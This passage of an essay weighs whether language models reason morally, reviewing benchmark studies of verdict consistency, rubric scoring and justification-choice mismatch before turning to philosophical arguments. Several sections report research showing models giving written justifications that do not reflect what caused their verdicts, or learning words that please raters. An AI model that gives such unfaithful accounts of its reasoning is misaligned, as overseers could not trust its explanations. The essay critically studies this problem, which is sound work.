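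Suppose a model recommends the upgrade at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 as the price rises. The net change is 0.6 and the total movement is 1.0, so *M* is 0.6 before the correction for chance. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.168, so *D* is about 0.33. If *S* is 0.8 and the model chooses correctly in 90% of the clear cases, *P* is also 0.8, and the overall score is about 0.6.

The nine models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM 5.1 and Mistral Large 2512. Several responded sensibly to the price. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. Llama's and Mistral's recommendations barely changed with the price.

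But wording alone could change a model's behaviour just as much. Claude had the largest gap, with rates of action 99 percentage points apart on two paraphrases of the same situation. The largest gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Kimi, and only Mistral stayed below 50, at 46. No model did well on all four measures in all three scenarios.

These are the largest gaps across 15 combinations of scenario and stakes, so they don't describe typical behaviour. A large gap is also easier to understand near a tipping point, where even a careful person may be almost undecided and a small change in wording can decide the answer. Libert and colleagues did not test the paraphrases on people, so nobody knows how much human answers would have varied. But in the financial scenario, the sensitivity of the data had little effect on most models' answers, while the choice of paraphrase had a large effect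 on several of them. One would expect the opposite from a system responding to moral reasons.

The decisiveness score is flawed because its formula uses an action rate averaged over five paraphrases. Six models scored below 0.20 in that scenario, and Libert and colleagues infer that the same prompt led to opposite actions about half the time. But a model that always acts under three paraphrases and never under the other two has an average rate of 0.6 and a *D* of only 0.04, even though it never gives two answers to the same prompt. Some of the apparent indecision may therefore be sensitivity to wording, counted a second time.

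Claude had a different problem in the financial scenario. It was decisive and almost always disclosed the details, but it did so even when the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. Openness is normally a good reason to answer a customer's question, but it is a poor reason to give him information that may be wrong, so Claude was making the same choice even when the reason for it no longer applied.

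A high score does not show that a model is weighing reasons either. In the chemical scenario, several models got near-perfect scores by consistently doing what the engineer asked, whether the leak was contained or threatened a school, and by handling the clear cases correctly. A simple rule with a couple of exceptions would score as well. For this reason, Libert and colleagues call their test a floor, and they acknowledge that training models to pass it could make them more rigid.

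They wrote new scenarios partly because models may recognize published ones. In an earlier scenario, an AI agent has the chance to commit insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never did so in 27,000 reworded trials, which could mean that they reliably refuse insider trading in general or that they had learned to refuse this particular story. Llama 3.3, by contrast, committed insider trading in none of the runs with some company names and in 88.7% of the runs with others.

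The exact rates may not apply to models released since these tests. The four models in the main Reddit study are older than most of the nine here, but the tests are too different to show whether models are improving.

### Marking the reasons that models give

A verdict can be right for the wrong reasons, so other researchers score the analysis behind it. MoReBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each one, and Zhu and Lazar describe how the scoring works. A rubric usually has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults. An automated judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If the weights are +3, +2 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns 3 + 2 = 5 of 7 possible points, or 71%.

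Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%. These scores look disappointing if the models failed to recognize the missing considerations, but Zhu and Lazar replied in June 2026 that an essay can omit a consideration its author knows about. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. The same automated judge then checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's version.

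| Model | Human criteria found in the model's rubric (%) | Score for an open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The last four models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Yet Llama 3.1 8B wrote better rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, the rubric test may be too easy. The instructions asked for at least 20 criteria, and the scoring did not penalize irrelevant ones. The judge also counted a criterion as a match if it made the same point in negative form. A long list of sensible, general advice could therefore match many human criteria without much understanding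 of the case.

One test would be to mark a model's rubric against the human rubric for a different dilemma. If it still matched 60% of the criteria, much of the 89% would come from advice that fits almost any case. Zhu and Lazar don't report such a control. They did compare the model and human rubrics by embedding similarity, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and found that the models matched only 53.5% of the human concepts. They rightly warn that this measure can miss moral similarities, but the difference between 53.5% and 89% shows how much the result depends on the method of comparison.

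They also found that models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers'. In one dilemma, for example, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric mentioned that the other members might be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. Only GPT-5.4's rubric mentioned that the investigation was incomplete, that the journalist, a lifelong fan, might be biased, and that he could consult his editor.

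All these points are useful, but the human ones are more specific to the moral problem. Across the whole comparison, most of the models' extra criteria were about practical wisdom, framing or the limits of what one knows. Without those categories, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. GPT-5.4 helped decide which criteria were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, at 4.44. It may have favoured its own criteria, but it also wrote more criteria than the other models in that comparison, which could also explain the result.

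Zhu and Lazar have a stronger argument about the human rubrics. MoReBench told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but some are very specific. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the patient's therapist "with an unclear path forward". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria like this, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the models' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

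This shows that some of the lost points came from strict marking, and the old rubrics may have demanded too much. But the revised criteria are so easy that they hardly distinguish one model from another. Among five models that the researchers checked separately, the three stronger ones met 96.3% of the revised criteria and the two small ones met 94.4%. Near-perfect scores on these criteria are therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

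Zhu and Lazar also point out that no philosophers wrote open answers for the same judge to mark, so nobody knows whether 70% is a poor score. They are right to reject the simple conclusion that models are bad at moral reasoning. The evidence that models are good at it is weaker. The models had to weight each of their criteria, but the comparison with the human rubrics ignored those weights, so it tested only whether the models could list considerations, not weigh them.

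### Justifications that don't match the choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the connection between what models say and what they choose. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other models then sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The first two stages concern punishment and self-interest, the next two social expectations and rules, and the last two general principles.

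About 86% of the models' answers were in the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's. This alone isn't very revealing, because language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, and a philosophy lecturer might get similar results.

Kasat and colleagues found what they call moral decoupling, in which a model gives a high-stage justification but chooses an action that fits a lower stage. The gaps between justification and action were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smaller in models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1. Across all the models, justifications and choices were still fairly closely related.

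The way they coded the choices makes these gaps hard to interpret. Their charts treat breaking a rule as the principled act, but people can also have principled reasons for keeping one. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, almost all the models followed the rule. Someone who says the doctor should be honest because patients have a right to make their own decisions is choosing in line with a principle, but this coding could make that answer look inconsistent.

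Kasat and colleagues also argue that the models are not really reasoning about the dilemmas, because the stage of their moral reasoning hardly varied from one dilemma to another. But their choices did vary, with almost all the models breaking the rule in the trolley case and keeping it in the doctor's case. A person who appeals to rights and duties in both cases is not ignoring the difference between them.

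The study's data are also inconsistent. One table puts 14% of the answers below Stage 5, but a chart in the appendix shows such answers from only two models, at about 11% each, which would be under 2% of the total. No human raters checked the stages assigned to the answers. The study is therefore weak evidence for how often models' justifications fail to match their choices, though such a mismatch is a real possibility.

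### How a model can name a reason without following it

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. An explanation that comes after a verdict therefore cannot have produced it. In the Earl Grey tea case, the models gave their verdicts before they mentioned the girlfriend's autonomy. The same features of the story might have influenced both the verdicts and the explanations, but an explanation does not prove that they did.

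If the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the text that leads to the verdict and may influence it. This may be one reason changing the order altered so many answers in the Reddit study. But a model can write a sensible paragraph about autonomy and still base its verdict mainly on another part of the prompt, such as the narrator's confident tone or the name of a company. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its answer.

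Training may encourage this. When developers reward answers that human raters like, models can learn that raters approve of words such as "dignity" and "rights" in discussions of moral dilemmas. Learning when a person's rights should change the decision is a separate and harder task. Similarly, Snoswell and colleagues say that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict how well its behaviour conforms to them.

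The case of the borrowed weapons suggests a practical test. Suppose a model says that the borrower should keep them because their owner is dangerous. A tester could make three changes:

1. The owner recovers and is no longer dangerous. If the model still says to keep the weapons, danger was probably not what determined its verdict.
2. The owner has a different name. If the verdict changes, something irrelevant is affecting it.
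3. The tester edits the model's explanation, replacing the owner's danger with his inability to make a valid demand, and lets the model continue to a verdict about his cloak. If the verdict never depends on which explanation is there, the written reason is doing no work.

Passing the first two tests would be good evidence that the model's verdict depends on the danger, whatever explanation it writes. The third test checks the written explanation. A model could pass the first two and fail the third, because it might respond to the danger without using its explanation.

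People also give reasons that did not produce their judgments, so a system that does this may still reason in some cases. But a good explanation should not count as evidence of good reasoning until someone has checked that the verdict depends on it.

### Cases that arrive with the reasons picked out

All of these tests give the model a fairly short description of a moral problem. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging", because whoever prepared the case has already highlighted the features that matter. Almost every paper in their survey uses it. Only one gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the moral details, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

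Taking cases from real life doesn't solve the problem. The man who wrote about his girlfriend's tea chose to mention her anxiety and leave out most of their day. He also told the model which of his actions to judge. The smart-home scenario describes the customer's confusion and money worries. A real support agent might have to notice a remark about her budget in an old call record, among dozens of notes about passwords and broken thermostats, and realize that it matters for today's sale.

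*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing how well models and ethicists identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them and combined them into a judgment. Zhu and Lazar report that under favourable conditions, judges rated the models' moral reasoning at least as highly as people's. But Libert and colleagues report that when cases also contained irrelevant details, the models failed to pick out the relevant ones.

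## Whether a successful simulation would be moral reasoning

Suppose engineers fixed every weakness that these tests have found, and a program that learned from judged cases ran a storeroom where people leave their belongings. The program talks to the owners and controls the lock. When a man who has lost his mind demands his axe, it gives him his cloak but keeps the axe, explaining that he might hurt somebody. It returns the axe once he recovers. In every case anyone has tried, it does what the best judges would do and cites the reasons they would cite. Some philosophers would still deny that it reasons morally, and others would say that nobody could build it.

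### Whether anyone could build it

An argument that nobody could comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to such weapons that would survive any improvement in the technology. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains, they thought existing objections were too contingent. Their first objection is roughly this:

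1. Nobody can capture good moral judgment in a list of rules.
2. A computer can only follow a list of rules.
3. So no computer can replicate good moral judgment.

The first premise is the uncodifiability thesis. It is weaker than particularism, since someone can hold that moral judgment needs principles but that no set of principles is enough. Purves and colleagues point out that even defenders of moral rules accept something like it. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions, and the rule-consequentialist Brad Hooker says that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

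The usual reply is Dancy's point that a neural network can learn from cases without any rules about morality. This reply shows that "a list of rules" is ambiguous. If it means moral rules that somebody could apply mechanically, the first premise is plausible but the second is false of a neural network. If it means any finite procedure, the second premise is true, but the first becomes the claim that no finite procedure could produce a wise person's judgments. The difficulty of writing moral rules is poor evidence for that claim, because nobody can write down rules for recognizing a friend's face either, yet neural networks recognize faces.

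Graff (2024) agrees that networks may get around the lack of a code, but argues that they still lack *moral sensitivity*, the practical skill of recognizing which features of a situation are morally relevant and in what way. This skill resembles perception more than deduction, and often involves recognizing features that never recur. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of a friendship, where a shared history can matter a great deal even though no other friendship has the same one. Or suppose a patient refuses his medicine and a care robot must decide whether to tell his family. The answer depends partly on whether the family is overbearing, which may show in their tone of voice or how often they visit.

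A network could in theory pick up such things from examples. But Graff, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, worries that any finite set of examples fits countless patterns. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2*n*, which continues with 10. They also fit 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), which continues with 34. People usually continue a series, or a moral lesson, in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. A child already looks where an adult points and minds being hurt. When she does something wrong, the adult labels the act and also asks how she would feel if someone did it to her.

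A network has neither human biology nor a human upbringing, so it may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Graff imagines a care robot that learns to stop a forgetful patient from buying food containing gluten. All its examples involved ordinary bread, so it learned to react to anything that looks like bread. When gluten-free bread comes onto the market, the robot stops the patient from buying that too. More training examples would help, but nobody can foresee every change that might matter.

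This rejoinder is good, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the argument about weapons does. Graff accepts that a system trained on examples could, in principle, do the right thing as often as a good person, and denies only that anyone could reliably know this in advance. Language models have also weakened part of Graff's case. Graff says that people can correct a network only by retraining it, because they cannot ask it to imagine someone else's point of view. That was true of Guarini's classifier, but a shop assistant could tell a robot with a language model that the bread contains no gluten. It is still hard to tell whether the robot has understood the point of the correction or will make a similar mistake with gluten-free pasta.

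### Performance and competence

Graff calls the more modest goal a *functionally moral system*, meaning one that is not a full moral agent but does the morally right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations. Doing the right thing means choosing any morally acceptable option, so the system need not make the same choice as a particular judge. The range can be as wide as ordinary life or as narrow as distributing supplies in one hospital.

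For "sufficient reliability", Graff asks for both a good record and signs that the right choices come from a reliable capacity. A system might have done the right thing so far because its other goals happened never to conflict with morality. If the storeroom program returned belongings only when this saved space, and every dangerous owner so far had left something small, its record would look excellent, but it would return a large axe to a dangerous owner.

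Julia Haas and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Nature* in 2026, between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains with the help of the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, that performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence matters even to people who want only good performance, because it is probably the best evidence that the performance will continue in new situations.

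Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the *facsimile problem*. A language model may write exactly what a competent reasoner would, without any of the competence. Models' training data includes most of the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them, so a model can reproduce a good answer along with its reasons. The storeroom program's explanations are therefore weaker evidence of competence than the same words from a human attendant. Graff treats citing appropriate reasons as a sign of moral understanding in people. This sign is less reliable in models, because few people could recite thousands of good answers that they didn't understand.

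As a remedy, Haas and colleagues suggest writing questions that no model has seen, designed to mislead a system that guesses what people want to hear. They would also vary relevant and irrelevant details. In a case about lying to one's wife, for example, it matters whether the lie keeps her surprise party secret, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but that future ones might be.

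Snoswell and colleagues would also ask whether the model's justifications are true accounts of how it reached its verdicts. None of the 69 papers they surveyed investigated this. They want true accounts partly because these help people predict what a model will do. If the storeroom program really kept the axe because of the danger, a customer can predict that it will also keep a dangerous owner's gun, but she can predict nothing from an explanation that only sounds good.

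The facsimile problem concerns evidence, and better tests can reduce it. It would be a mistake to define a facsimile as something no test could distinguish from real moral reasoning, because testers would then have nothing to look for and the dispute would be about what reasoning is.

### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

The storeroom program might work by predicting what good judges would say. Predicting a verdict is a different task from deciding what to do, even if both give the same answer every time. A sports commentator may correctly predict that a player will pass the ball without having any view on whether she should.

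When people's moral judgments are mistaken, predicting them and reasoning morally should give different answers. Suppose most pupils in a class forget to carry a digit and work out 27 + 15 as 32. A program that predicts their answers should output 32, while one that does the sum should output 42. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues use a similar comparison, with a system that reproduces people's arithmetic errors, to distinguish predicting popular moral verdicts from moral reasoning. Choosing better judges makes errors rarer, but the program would still be designed to reproduce the remaining errors rather than correct them.

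Different evidence also bears on the two questions. Suppose the judges ruled that the storeroom should keep a man's axe because he was shouting threats, and it later turns out that he was rehearsing a play. This is a strong reason to return the axe, but it does not change what the judges ruled. A tester could give the program this information. The program should still answer "keep the axe" when asked what the judges ruled, but it should open the lock when deciding what to do.

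Prediction can involve reasoning. To predict a chess champion's moves in positions that nobody has played before, a program has to be good at finding strong moves, and predicting the last line of an unfamiliar sum requires something equivalent to addition. Similarly, a program that accurately predicts wise judges' verdicts in quite new cases may need to work out which reasons apply. The fact that a language model was originally trained to predict text therefore does not show that it cannot reason.

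Someone could also decide by predicting what another person would do. An attendant who knows she is a poor judge might ask what Socrates would do and then do it. She has reasoned, but her reason is that Socrates is trustworthy, and she may not know why the axe should stay in the storeroom. If engineers connect a program that predicts judges' verdicts directly to the lock, the engineers have made the decision to trust the judges. To make that decision itself, the program would have to be able to stop trusting the judges when it had good evidence that they were wrong. Without that ability, it treats their recorded verdicts as final, which is the problem raised in the authority objection.

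### Acting for the right reasons

In their second objection, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might make every decision as well as a person or better. They argue that something would still be wrong with its decisions, because it could not make them for the right reasons.

They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country goes to war in self-defence against a state where most people belong to that group, and he eagerly joins the army. He kills only enemy soldiers whom the rules of war allow him to kill, but he does it out of hatred. Most people find this disturbing, even though a decent soldier could have fired the same shots. A machine doesn't hate anybody, so a closer comparison is a sociopath who follows the rules but doesn't treat the harm he causes as a reason against causing it.

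Purves and colleagues think machines are in the sociopath's position. To act for a reason, an agent must take some fact to be a reason. On one account, this requires an attitude much like a belief. On another, the agent must have the fact in mind when it considers the act. They deny that artificial intelligence can have either attitude. On their view, the storeroom program keeps the axe when the owner is dangerous, but his being dangerous is not its reason for doing so.

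The two soldiers make people uneasy partly because of what they might do if the rules changed. The racist would presumably murder civilians if he could get away with it. That fear doesn't apply to the storeroom program if testers have checked how it behaves when nobody is watching and when no rule applies. A soldier who reliably spared civilians but felt nothing for them would be less disturbing, though many people would still prefer one who cared.

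The rest of the objection is about moral worth. The philosopher Julia Markovits holds that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and Purves and colleagues say that their objection fits her account. But people can reason well about morality without acting for moral reasons. A student who cares only about her grade may identify every consideration in an exam question about euthanasia, weigh them sensibly and reach the right answer. Her essay contains moral reasoning even though writing it doesn't make her a good person. The objection therefore leaves open whether the storeroom program is doing moral reasoning, unless even recognizing a moral reason takes an attitude that machines can't have.

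The objection also has a limited practical effect. Purves and colleagues apply it to an improved landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. This landmine chooses whom to kill without having the right reasons, so the objection counts against it but not against an ordinary landmine, which makes no choice. Purves and colleagues accept this odd result but add that the improved landmine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians.

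### Storms and sums

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued more generally that running the right program is not enough for a mind. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought that a simulation of understanding need not involve any understanding. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and the man follows the book to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand them either if it only follows such instructions.

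If the man used the storeroom's program instead, he could pass an excellent explanation of why the owner should not have his axe out of the room without knowing that the conversation was about an axe. Johnson makes a related complaint in *Computer systems* (2006), where she argues that people who regard computers as moral agents start with a computer model that represents moral thought and end by treating it as a form of moral thought. She calls this step unjustified but understandable, because computers do things in the world as well as representing it.

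Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states. They reply that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. A calculator that simulates a person adding 27 and 15 gets 42, and it is natural to say that it has added them. A program that simulates a chess player plays chess. A simulated storm is not a storm because a storm consists of wind and water, which the computer lacks. If reasoning consists of moving from considerations to a conclusion in the right way, it is more like addition than like a storm. Functionalists also say that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese.

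Horty's reason model gives Searle's side a good example. A program might rank p1 above d1, where p1 stands for a promise and d1 for an owner's rage. It would make the same calculation if p1 meant that a cake had a good flavour and d1 that it was too dry. Nothing in the program makes it about promises rather than baking, so any moral subject matter comes from the person who reads the labels. (Searle would add that even a calculator adds only in the sense that people read its symbols as numbers.)

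The storeroom program is in a better position. It has an internal state that changes when an owner makes threats and changes back when he recovers, and this state affects both the lock and the program's output about danger. A functionalist can say that the state represents danger because of these connections. Searle replied that cameras and motors only supply more symbols, but it is hard to see why the same objection wouldn't apply to a brain, which receives the world as electrical signals. He thought that brains have causal powers that programs lack, though he could not say exactly what gives brains those powers.

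The comparison with storms therefore can't show whether simulated moral reasoning is moral reasoning, because it works only if we already know that reasoning is like a storm. It does show that "the program reasons morally" doesn't follow from "the program reproduces moral reasoning". The comparison with addition seems right for weighing reasons but less convincing for feelings such as sympathy. Someone who thinks that recognizing cruelty takes actual sympathy can accept that calculators add and still deny that the storeroom program recognizes cruelty.

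### If reasoning requires a mind that intends

Johnson sets out the conditions that philosophers have traditionally placed on action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving.
3. The mental states cause the movement and direct it at something in the world.
4. The movement has an outward effect.
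5. The effect is on somebody whom it can harm or help.

She thinks computers can satisfy the last four, except for the requirement that their internal states be mental. The storeroom program's internal states make the lock open or stay shut, and this affects the owner and anyone he might attack. But she denies that a computer has mental states, and says that even if it did, it could not form an intention that comes from its own freedom. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary, but only John forms an intention to shoot Mary, and he does so. She attributes this difference to the men's freedom.

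On this view, a case-based system would qualify only if it had beliefs and desires and freely formed an intention to follow its verdict. Adding more cases would not help it qualify. No test of its behaviour could show that it had qualified, because a system without freedom might behave in exactly the same way. Some programs are unpredictable, but Johnson says there is no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason to be unsure whether computers can be moral agents, but it does not support her stronger conclusion that they never can be.

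Similar problems arise for the view that moral judgment must involve conscious experience. To apply this view, an observer would need a theory of which physical systems are conscious, and could not derive that theory from any pattern of correct verdicts.

Johnson's conditions are for moral agency, but people can reason about what someone else ought to do without intending to act themselves. The conditions are more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible. Johnson argues that a computer acts together with its designers and users. If the storeroom program gives a dangerous man his axe, its designers and users cannot excuse themselves by saying that the program made the choice, even if its learning made its behaviour hard to foresee.

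### If responsiveness to reasons is enough

On another view, a system reasons morally if its judgments depend in the right way on moral reasons, regardless of what it is made of or whether it has feelings. Zhu and Lazar's definition of moral reasoning is consistent with this view. It requires the ability to identify the morally relevant facts, convert them into considerations, weigh considerations that conflict, and recommend a reasonable action that fits the weighing. They acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

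Snoswell and colleagues set a slightly different standard because they doubt that most hard moral questions have one answer that everyone must accept. They expect a reasonable agent to reach verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. The last requirement is a helpful addition. If the storeroom program mistook an actor's rehearsal for real threats, its mistake would be reasonable, since a careful attendant might make it too. Returning a madman's axe because his coat was blue would be an unreasonable mistake.

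To count as reasoning morally, a case-based system would have to find the relevant features in an ordinary description or scene, without an encoder to pick them out. Its verdict would have to depend on those features rather than on details that happen to accompany them. It would also have to weigh them in combinations that its case base doesn't contain, and be able to question a stored verdict that conflicts with the reasons. If it offered explanations, they would have to match what actually determined the verdict. These requirements don't rule out learning from cases, but a program that only copied the verdict of the nearest stored case would fail them.

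Observation can provide good evidence. Testers can vary the cases, and they can also find the internal state that seems to represent danger and alter it while leaving the story unchanged. If the verdict changes as it should, that state is probably helping to produce it. Wittgenstein's point still applies, since a system may pass every test so far and then treat the next case bizarrely. But the same is true of people, and we still think we can learn whether a colleague has good judgment.

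A lookup table is a harder problem. Suppose a committee of wise people describes cases by 20 features, each present or absent, and fills in a verdict for all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The table responds correctly to every change in the features, and no test within those 20 features could distinguish it from a system that weighs them. Yet it only stores the results of weighing that the committee did.

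This shows that responsiveness must concern how a system reaches its verdicts as well as which verdicts it reaches. But behaviour can still be evidence. With 100 features, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is far more than any computer could store. A program of ordinary size that correctly handles freely chosen combinations of so many features can't be looking them all up, so it must be using some general pattern in how the features bear on the verdict. Testers can then investigate whether using that pattern amounts to weighing reasons.

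Of the views considered here, this one fits the ordinary idea of moral reasoning best. It counts the student, but not the table, as reasoning, even though the student cares only about her grade. It also explains why a correct verdict with a borrowed explanation is not enough.

### If reliable conduct is enough

A hospital or a city may only need a system that acts acceptably, whether or not it reasons morally. By this standard, even the lookup table qualifies if its 20 features are the ones that matter. A case-based system would have to choose a morally acceptable option often enough across the situations it will face.

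Observation can come close to showing this when those situations are much like the ones in the test. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because a system with a 0.1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of making none. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of cases. The care robot could correctly stop the patient from buying bread 3,000 times and still fail the day gluten-free bread arrived.

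For this reason, Graff would confine such systems to areas where people can list nearly all the relevant features and state exactly how they matter. One possibility is disaster triage, in which medical staff must divide scarce resources among many patients. Many countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly because people think the choice should not depend on a nurse's personal feelings. Graff thinks a system with explicit rules, or a mixture of rules and learning, might work, but he still distrusts one that learns entirely from examples. A program like GenEth, which learns a principle from cases and lets people read it, would be easier to check than a network.

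A decision needs to be more than official and impersonal. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in claiming childcare benefits. Most had made innocent administrative errors. Members of parliament and journalists partly blamed a system in which officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases. Graff points out that it is hard to write general rules for telling an honest mistake from a dishonest one.

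In other areas, people may accept a system that sometimes makes bad moral choices because the alternative is worse. Graff's example is driverless cars, which could save many lives that would otherwise be lost to human drivers' ordinary mistakes. Purves and colleagues make a similar concession about weapons. They think there is always a strong reason not to let a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that this reason could be outweighed if the machine behaved much better than human soldiers.
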